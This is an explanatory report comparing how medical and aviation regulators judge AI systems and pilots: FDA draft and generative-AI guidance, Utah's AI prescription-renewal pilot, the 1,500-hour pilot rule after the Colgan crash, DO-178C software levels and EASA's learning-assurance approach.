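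The guidance is still a draft. In its plans for the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA listed the final version among its lower priorities. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency moved it in October to the top-priority group, which it plans to complete within 12 months. Even final guidance is only a recommendation, and a company can use another approach that satisfies the law.

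### Retraining on more data

The FDA treats retraining as a change that could make a device better or worse, so retraining a device on another 200,000 scans would not by itself show that it had become more trustworthy.

A company can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes which modifications the company intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release the updates it covers without a new application for each, but other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

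Suppose a plan allows retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as the new version finds at least 90% of tumours overall and at least 85% on each type of scanner. The company adds its 200,000 scans, and the overall detection rate rises from 90% to 93%. But on portable scanners it falls from 88% to 80%, because few of the new scans came from them. The company can't release this version under the plan, even though the new version has more training experience and a higher overall detection rate than the old one.

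Retesting can also mislead when a company tests many versions. If it tries 20 retrained versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, assuming the results are independent. The FDA therefore wants to know which version a company tested, how it differs from the version on sale, and whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the test results.

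### How well companies have tested devices in practice

The draft sets considerably higher standards than many devices on the market have publicly met. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), where the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a new clinical study.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 devices, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on old records. For 93, they mentioned no testing at more than one site. Only 71 summaries gave the number of cases, and the median was 300. If 150 of 300 patients were ill and the device detected 90% of those 150, its detection rate would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup with 15 ill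 patients, the same rate would be uncertain by about 15 points.

In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues examined 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226. Companies had tested 148 on new patients, including 22 in randomised trials.

Both teams could count only what was public, and the FDA sees test results that companies keep confidential. A retrospective study can also be adequate for a tool that measures the size of a heart chamber on a scan. But a hospital choosing between two products has to rely on public information. If it finds no test results, it may well use the number of training images in the brochure instead.

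### Examining software like a doctor

The methods in the draft work best for a device with a narrow job, such as finding tumours on scans. Generative AI, which includes language models, can take almost any question and can answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

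Regulators have traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but the FDA says the range for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). Medical schools have the same problem, since they can't test a student on every situation she will face in her career (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The FDA is therefore considering a *competency-based approach*, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify.

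The amount of evidence would depend on risk, which the FDA proposes to judge in two ways. One is how independently the software acts. At the low end it only gives information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. Further up, it directs someone to do something, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples:

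| What the software does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a person what to do | Use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

According to Innolitics, a company couldn't lower its product's risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can gradually turn into advice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency may treat software for patients as riskier than software for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a bad answer.

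Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's scheme leaves open which generative tools count as medical devices and how much evidence the agency would want for each level of risk.

The assessment would start with *benchmarking*, the equivalent of the written exams. The FDA lists ten things a company might test, depending on the product. They include knowing current guidelines, calculating doses, asking useful follow-up questions, and recognising an emergency. Sending everyone to hospital would count against the software, just as missing a heart attack would.

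Two of the ten address weaknesses in language models that ordinary exams miss. Testers would repeat and reword a question to see whether the answer changes. They would also treat false confidence on uncertain matters as a safety failure, which would remove some of the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues found in standard tests.

Extra training experience can make a good exam result less convincing, because a larger training text is more likely to contain a public benchmark's questions. The FDA recognises this problem and is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test questions. According to the FDA's summary of its 2024 advisory meeting, one speaker said that standard data sets make large comparisons possible, but that developers may fit their models too closely to them.

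The next stage is *clinical confirmation*, which is closer to residency. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour and contact with patients:

1. The company runs the software on real records from past patients.
2. The software runs in a working clinic, but nobody treating patients sees its output. This is called *shadow deployment*.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the software.
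4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Researchers follow new patients in a study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the last of these. In every case, the FDA would assess the finished product as people will use it, rather than the general-purpose model inside it. A company that builds a diabetes adviser on a famous language model would not get an exemption on the grounds that the model was trained on most of the internet. The language model's developer could send the FDA confidential information about its training data for companies to refer to in their applications, but each company would still have to show that its own product works.

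The FDA also has to decide what score is good enough. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible standards, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is usually harder to match, because its members can correct one another's mistakes. Software that matched the median clinician would be better than half of the clinicians a patient might otherwise see. Software could match either standard on average and still make mistakes that no doctor would make.

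### Monitoring after release

The discussion paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might approve a product whose benefits and risks are less certain if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. It would also have to detect changes to a language model that another company supplies, since an update to that model could suddenly change the product.

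Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, argues that this trade is good for everyone. A study done months before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring shows how the product does with the people who really use it. This is a good argument, particularly for software that changes often. But patients bear the extra uncertainty in the meantime, and monitoring can miss rare errors. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 2,000 conversations, and clinicians review 1,000 out of 100,000. About 50 patients will get dangerous advice, and the reviewers have only a 39% chance of seeing any of those conversations.

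The FDA may not make this trade anyway. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has said before that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence. In her experience, it has been reluctant to act on that idea. She also thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for what device makers already do. Her most useful criticism is that the FDA doesn't explain how a company should set the pass mark when a product's answers vary and the product keeps changing.

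The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA doesn't address whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but warns that a badly calibrated system for doing so could delay patients' access to useful tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

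### Proposals to license AI

Some researchers would go further and give AI systems something like a medical licence. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) raised the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. Innolitics names three papers that the FDA cites, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel and an article by David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, the FDA's former head of digital health. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's summary of two recent proposals. The proposals describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules, and suggest licensing exams, supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reporting instead.

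It is unclear who would issue such a licence. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices, and software that does a doctor's job could fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question how far the FDA's authority extends over such software. A senator has released draft legislation that would give the agency new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

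In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and after that the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

Before the pilot, the company's evidence came from 500 urgent-care cases, in which it reported that the software's treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. That result is impressive, but it gave only indirect support for the pilot, because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on the same blood-pressure tablets. The 250 reviewed renewals are much better evidence because they involve the actual task and actual patients.

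Two hundred and fifty renewals are still a fairly small sample. If none contained a mistake, the rule of three would put the error rate for that class of drug below about 1.2%. That limit may be acceptable for renewals, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and many mistakes would do little harm before someone noticed, but it would be far too weak for starting treatment after a stroke. The reviewers could also miss some errors. If a patient forgot to mention a new symptom and the software didn't ask, the renewal might look fine to the doctor too.

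### Does the comparison with doctors hold?

Licensing exams are useful for judging doctors partly because people who can pass them tend to have other abilities that doctors need. In a study of about 61,000 hospital stays under doctors who had trained abroad, Norcini and colleagues (2014) found that each extra point on the exam's clinical knowledge step was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate. Someone who can identify the signs of a heart attack on a multiple-choice exam has usually also learned to ask patients about them, because medical school teaches both.

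A language model may be able to pass a medical exam without being able to treat patients safely. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US licensing exam in 2023, but it would have been unwise for any state to let it treat patients. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answers to medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this fall is probably because the new questions were harder for anyone, but the wide range suggests that some models had relied much more than others on recognising familiar answers.

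Bean and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. This was partly because users left out important details that a good doctor would have asked for.

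Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. The result is still a serious objection to licensing by written exam, because the exam score did not reveal the problem. Until 2021 the US licensing exam included a day of consultations with actors, which would have had a better chance of revealing it. Examiners dropped that part and left such skills to medical schools and residency programmes. The FDA's list for software includes actors, so a chatbot might one day have to take a similar test.

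Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that they want supervised practice as well as exams. If a model can answer questions but can't talk to patients, its supervisors should find out before it works alone. Supervised practice measures performance on the task itself, so it doesn't depend on whether a model's abilities are correlated in the way a person's are.

Software is in some ways easier to test than a resident. In shadow deployment, it can assess every patient in a hospital for months without putting any of them at risk, whereas a resident learns by treating people. Testers can also give it the same rare emergency 500 times in different words, which no residency programme can arrange.

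But supervision that is adequate for a resident may be too light for software. Supervisors know roughly which mistakes beginners make, and a resident who is unsure can ask for help. Language models can fail on easy cases after succeeding on hard ones, so a supervisor may relax at the wrong moment. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct renewals in a row may also stop reading them carefully. Utah could check for this by including a few deliberately wrong renewals. A software fault can also reach every clinic that uses the software on the same day, whereas a new doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

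A supervised stage also covers only the work that supervisors saw. Newly qualified doctors can take on unfamiliar cases partly because colleagues expect them to notice when to stop and ask, and nobody can yet assume that of a model. Utah's rule allows for this by requiring 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug. Even if software has correctly renewed 10,000 prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, a doctor still has to review its first 250 renewals for asthma inhalers.

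## How does aviation weigh hours against demonstrated skill?

Aviation regulators require airline pilots to qualify separately for each type of aircraft, much as Utah requires separate evidence for each class of drug. But aviation regulators also count experience more openly than medical regulators do. In the United States, a pilot generally needs 1,500 flight hours to work as an airline co-pilot, however well they fly.

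### The Colgan crash

Congress introduced this minimum after an accident. On the night of 12 February 2009, the crew of a Colgan Air turboprop let it get too slow while approaching Buffalo, New York. The controls began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the captain pulled it up. When an automatic system pushed the nose down, he pulled against it. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the first warning, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

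Both pilots had well over 1,500 hours. Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance* gives 3,379 for the captain and 2,244 for the first officer, as airlines call the co-pilot. The captain had only 109 hours in this type of aircraft, though, and the FAA's *Colgan Air Flight 3407, N200WQ* lists several flight tests he had failed, some of which Colgan didn't know about when it hired him. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, regulates aviation in the US.)

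His training had not prepared him for a full stall either. Airline pilots at the time practised only the approach to a stall. The test standard required them to add power and hold their altitude, and most examiners expected them to lose no more than 100 feet. Simulators couldn't reproduce how an airliner behaves after it stalls. So the captain's thousands of hours probably included nothing like the last half-minute of the flight, and the checks he had passed covered a different manoeuvre.

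In *Loss of Control on Approach*, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, identified the captain's response to the warning as the probable cause. The Board made 25 new recommendations, on subjects such as stall training, fatigue and records of failed tests, but none was for a minimum number of flight hours.

### What the rule requires

In 2010, Congress passed a law requiring airline co-pilots to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which captains already needed and which takes at least 1,500 flight hours. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026) reports that regional airlines had commonly hired co-pilots with as few as 250 hours before the law. The FAA set out the details in *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013).

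The total must include 500 hours of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. The FAA added a requirement for 50 hours in aircraft with more than one engine, up to half of which can be in a simulator. Many pilots build the rest of their hours by teaching beginners in small planes. The University of North Dakota told the FAA that an average instructor would log 2,100 hours before reaching 500 hours of cross-country flying, so for some pilots the cross-country requirement is harder to meet than the total.

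Some pilots can start with fewer hours:

| Background | Minimum flight hours |
|---|---|
| Military pilot training | 750 |
| Four-year aviation degree with at least 60 credit hours of relevant courses | 1,000 |
| Two-year aviation degree, or a four-year one with at least 30 such credit hours | 1,250 |
| Anyone else | 1,500 |

These pilots take the same tests as everyone else and can't be captains until they have the full 1,500 hours. The law allows fewer hours only where the courses improve safety more than the missing hours would, and the FAA concluded that structured teaching combined with flight training can do this. In effect, the FAA treats about two years of relevant courses as worth at least 500 hours in the air.

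An advisory committee wanted to go further and give extra credit for the hours most like airline flying. The FAA saw value in this but said that the law didn't permit it and that the committee's scheme would be too complicated to run.

### The argument over the hours

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, defends the rule by citing the safety record. Writing for the union, Perkinson reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the law, and a 99.8% fall in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024.

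The fall is real, but the rule may have contributed little to it. Co-pilots did not need the new certificate until August 2013. By then, US passenger airlines had gone more than four years without a fatal crash while still employing pilots with a few hundred hours. Other reforms also followed the Colgan accident. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and fly by hand, and to provide remedial training. Comparing the years before and after can't separate the effects of these changes.

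The FAA itself credited the hours with little safety benefit. It estimated that requiring the certificate would cost $6.4 billion over 20 years and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits." The rest of the rule, which included a new training course and a requirement for co-pilots to qualify on their type of aircraft, was estimated to cost $313 million and prevent $577 million in accident costs. FAA investigators had examined recent accidents in which the co-pilot had fewer than 1,500 hours, and traced them to problems that the training and the aircraft qualification addressed.

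That analysis covered only about seven airline accidents, too few to rule out a modest benefit. It also included three accidents in which neither pilot met the new minimum for their seat and the investigators concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome.

A better argument for hours is that they may help with emergencies nobody has trained for. Four weeks before the Colgan crash, an Airbus A320 lost power in both engines just after leaving New York. Chesley Sullenberger landed it in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. He had almost 20,000 hours, and he later became a prominent defender of the rule. His co-pilot had about 15,600 hours but only 37 in that type of aircraft, fewer than the Colgan captain had in the type he was flying. One good outcome is weak evidence about hours in general, and both men had more than ten times as many as the rule requires.

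The Regional Airline Association, which represents smaller carriers, argues that the rule makes new pilots worse. It says they learn commercial procedures and then spend more than a year building hours without encountering icing or thunderstorms or practising stall recovery. The association says they are out of practice by the time they qualify and do worse in airline training than recruits did before the rule. Studies of new recruits fit this claim, but recruits also changed in other ways at the same time.

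Both organisations have money at stake. A shortage of qualified pilots raises pay, which helps the union's members, while regional airlines want more applicants to choose from. Aviation Week's *ALPA Misleads On Safety, And It’s Hurting US Small Community Service* complains that the union, without evidence, presents a dispute about a pilot shortage as one about safety.

Airlines have tried to avoid the 1,500-hour rule. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy start at 750 hours, as military pilots can. Regional airlines supported the request and pilot groups opposed it (Werfelman, 2022, *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?*). The FAA refused, finding that the academy's programme was not comparable to military training (AVweb, *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition*). SkyWest set up a subsidiary that flies 30-seat jets under the rules for commuter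 airlines.

In 2023 Senator John Thune proposed changing the 1,500-hour rule to give more weight to the quality of training. FLYING's *Senate Amendment Could Alter 1,500-Hour Pilot Rule* reports that ALPA said this would weaken safety standards. The law Congress passed in 2024 kept the 1,500-hour requirement but told the FAA to create another reduced-hours route, based on training at an airline, according to RAA (2024).

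Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic when it asked for the exemption, now leads the FAA. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, he declined to commit to keeping the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025). AAAE's *Lawmakers Question Bedford about ATC Reform and 1,500-Hour Rule* quotes him as preferring "structured training as opposed to pure time building". By December he was telling senators that he supported the 1,500 hours combined with structured training.

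### Licences that depend on competence

Other countries rely much less on hours. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, introduced the *multi-crew pilot licence*. It qualifies people to be airline co-pilots after as few as 240 hours, many of them in simulators. Trainees learn early to work as one of two pilots, and they move through four stages by showing the skills each one requires. The licence still has a minimum number of hours, but it is less than a sixth of the American minimum.

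The FAA asked in its 2012 proposal whether it should offer something similar. Just over half of the 79 people and organisations that answered supported the idea. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University objected that there was too little data on how such pilots perform. The FAA agreed that the evidence was limited and left the question for a future committee.

A European airline can fly passengers to the US with a co-pilot who has 300 hours, but a US regional airline can't hire a civilian who has 900. European airlines have long hired co-pilots with a few hundred hours, and they have a very good safety record. This is evidence against a large benefit from the extra hours, though fatal accidents are now so rare in both Europe and the US that nobody could detect a small benefit.

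*Evidence-based training* applies the same idea to working pilots. Traditionally, airline pilots returned to the simulator every six months or so and became good at handling much the same emergencies each time, such as an engine failure just after take-off. In the newer method, which ICAO set out in a 2013 manual, airlines choose scenarios using accident reports and data from ordinary flights. Instructors then grade general skills, such as manual flying, communication and decision-making.

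A crew might have to deal with a sick passenger and then find that the nearest airport has closed. Because the pilots don't know what is coming, their results are better evidence than a rehearsed check of how they would handle a new task. But the grades depend more on the instructor's judgement, so airlines have to train instructors to grade consistently.

### A new type of aircraft

Even in the US, 1,500 hours only lets a pilot apply. The pilot must also pass a written and a practical test, complete the airline's own training, and hold a *type rating*, a qualification for one type of aircraft. A captain with 15,000 hours in Boeing 737s who wants to fly an Airbus A320 has to learn the aircraft, pass a test on it, and carry passengers under supervision before starting normal duty. To keep flying, airline pilots must also have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

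Earlier experience can make the practical test easier to arrange, but no pilot is excused from it because of their hours. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a pilot already qualified on one jet can take the whole test for another in a simulator. Pilots without suitable experience face extra conditions.

Regulators sometimes let a rating carry over when they judge two aircraft similar enough, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Pilots qualified on the previous 737 needed only a short computer course, which didn't mention new software that could push the nose down on its own. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered that software on two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people. Both captains had thousands of hours in 737s, but the older models didn't have that software. The FAA later required simulator training before anyone could fly the MAX.

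### How regulators approve aircraft software

Aircraft software doesn't log training hours, and the main standard for approving it gives no credit for how long the developers worked on it. The standard is DO-178C, published in 2011. Engineers first work out what would happen if a system failed, and the worst outcome determines how thoroughly they must check its software:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate for the system | Software level | Objectives to meet |
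|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 per 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 per 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 per 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The failure rates apply to the whole system, including its hardware and backups. Since nobody can test software for billions of hours, DO-178C requires evidence that developers specified, wrote and tested it properly. They have to link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it.

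At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning. In one test, both conditions are true, and the program must allow reverse thrust. Two more tests each make a different condition false, and the program must block reverse thrust in both. If a programmer had written "or" instead of "and", those two tests would fail.

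This evidence concerns what the developers did, so DO-178C gives some weight to development. But a team that spends ten years on a program gets no more credit than a team that meets the same objectives in two years.

### When past use counts

Developers can sometimes get credit for software that is already in use, through what DO-178C calls *product service history*. For example, a company may want to put an older navigation program in a new aircraft without producing all the usual evidence. It has to show that:

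- the software is the same, or that any changes since then don't undermine the record
- the old use was similar to the planned one, including the functions people relied on
- operators had an effective way of reporting failures, and the company analysed the reports
- the software ran for long enough, with few enough failures, for the level of safety required.

Suppose 200 aircraft have each flown 3,000 hours a year for five years with the same software version, for a total of 3 million hours. If nothing went wrong, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one per million hours. That limit is ten times lower than the target rate for a major failure but a thousand times higher than the target for a catastrophic one, so even a failure-free record of this length couldn't justify level A on its own. The record would also miss failures if pilots often restarted a frozen display without telling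 anyone.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996, showed why software's past use must be similar to its new use. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But Ariane 5 gained sideways speed faster, and a number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

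Even billions of training examples would not count as service history for a model, because the finished version exists only after training ends. Its service history can begin once airlines use it and record its failures, as with any other software.

### Learning assurance

DO-178C works poorly for neural networks. Engineers can't link each of a network's millions of numbers to a written requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much either, because processing a single image may run nearly all of it and still show almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

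The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed an approach it calls *learning assurance*. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, contains the fullest version so far. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. Companies can use it to prepare for approval, but it is not yet binding.

A company starts by stating the system's operational design domain. It then has to provide evidence of four properties:

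- *Completeness*: the data cover all the conditions in the domain.
- *Representativeness*: the data reflect how often those conditions occur in real use.
- *Generalisation*: the model also performs well on new cases from the domain.
- *Robustness*: small disturbances and unusual inputs don't cause large errors.

One of EASA's examples is a system by the Swiss company Daedalean that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. Suppose the developer of a similar system describes its domain with five factors: time of day, visibility, distance to the runway, surface type and surrounding terrain. If each factor has four ranges, there are 1,024 combinations, and sixty pictures of each would make a dataset of about 61,000. Another developer might have two million pictures from sunny afternoons at three desert airports. This dataset is more than 30 times as large, but it would cover only a handful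 of the combinations, and the developer could honestly claim approval only for those.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If the sun rarely shines straight into the camera, a representative set of pictures will include few where it does. The developer can add more, but must then use the real proportions to estimate how often the system will fail overall.

Quantity therefore matters mainly within each part of the domain. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask companies how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, whether testing covers abnormal as well as normal conditions, and how they will notice if performance declines in use. None of the suggested questions is about the total number of examples.

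### Where the rules stand

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI, and EASA has to fit them into aviation law. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. It builds on the 2024 guidance and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. A proposed third issue of that guidance followed on 3 June 2026.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out plans for both general specifications and changes to the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design, pilot licensing and air traffic control. A summary that EASA prepared for a conference in September 2026 did not list a second proposal covering the changes for particular fields. Companies can see what EASA is likely to want, but they don't yet have all the rules they will need to follow.

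The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan rather than a set of requirements, distinguishes AI that has finished learning before anyone uses it from AI that keeps learning in service. The second kind is much harder to approve because the version that passed the tests soon changes. The FAA wants to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm and learn from the results. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, which is a good reason to be careful when comparing a model's training to a pilot's hours.

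Both agencies hope to rely partly on an industry standard that SAE in the US and EUROCAE in Europe have been writing together. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It describes how to develop and check a machine-learning system for aviation, much as DO-178C does for ordinary software. The committee decided to start with models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use, which leaves out many newer systems.

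### Systems without a clear boundary

All of these approaches work only if someone can describe the conditions in which a system will operate. Five factors with four ranges each give 1,024 combinations, but 15 such factors give more than a billion. Nobody could list the factors for a language model that can answer any question a pilot might ask. Critics can therefore object that such rules suit the AI of ten years ago. If applied strictly, these rules would exclude the most capable systems, including some that might prevent accidents.

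Testers don't need to try every combination if most failures result from one or two factors. With 15 factors, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once. But these tests could miss a failure that needs three particular conditions together, and testers still need a list of the factors.

Limiting the job is more useful than limiting the model. EASA's 2024 guidance includes the example of a system that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot. Controllers have different accents and may phrase an instruction in many ways, but the system outputs only a frequency, which the pilot can compare with what the controller said. A company could test that one job thoroughly, whatever else the model can do.

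Another approach is to check the output. EASA says that a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For instance, an engineer could use a language model to draft flight software, as long as the software then went through the usual DO-178C process. The model's training would not matter, because the regulator would be approving the checked software.

Neither reply works for a system that advises a crew in an unforeseen emergency. The range of situations has no clear limit, and the pilots may not have time to check the advice (the crew in the Colgan accident had 27 seconds). EASA itself warns that simply putting a human in the loop is not enough.
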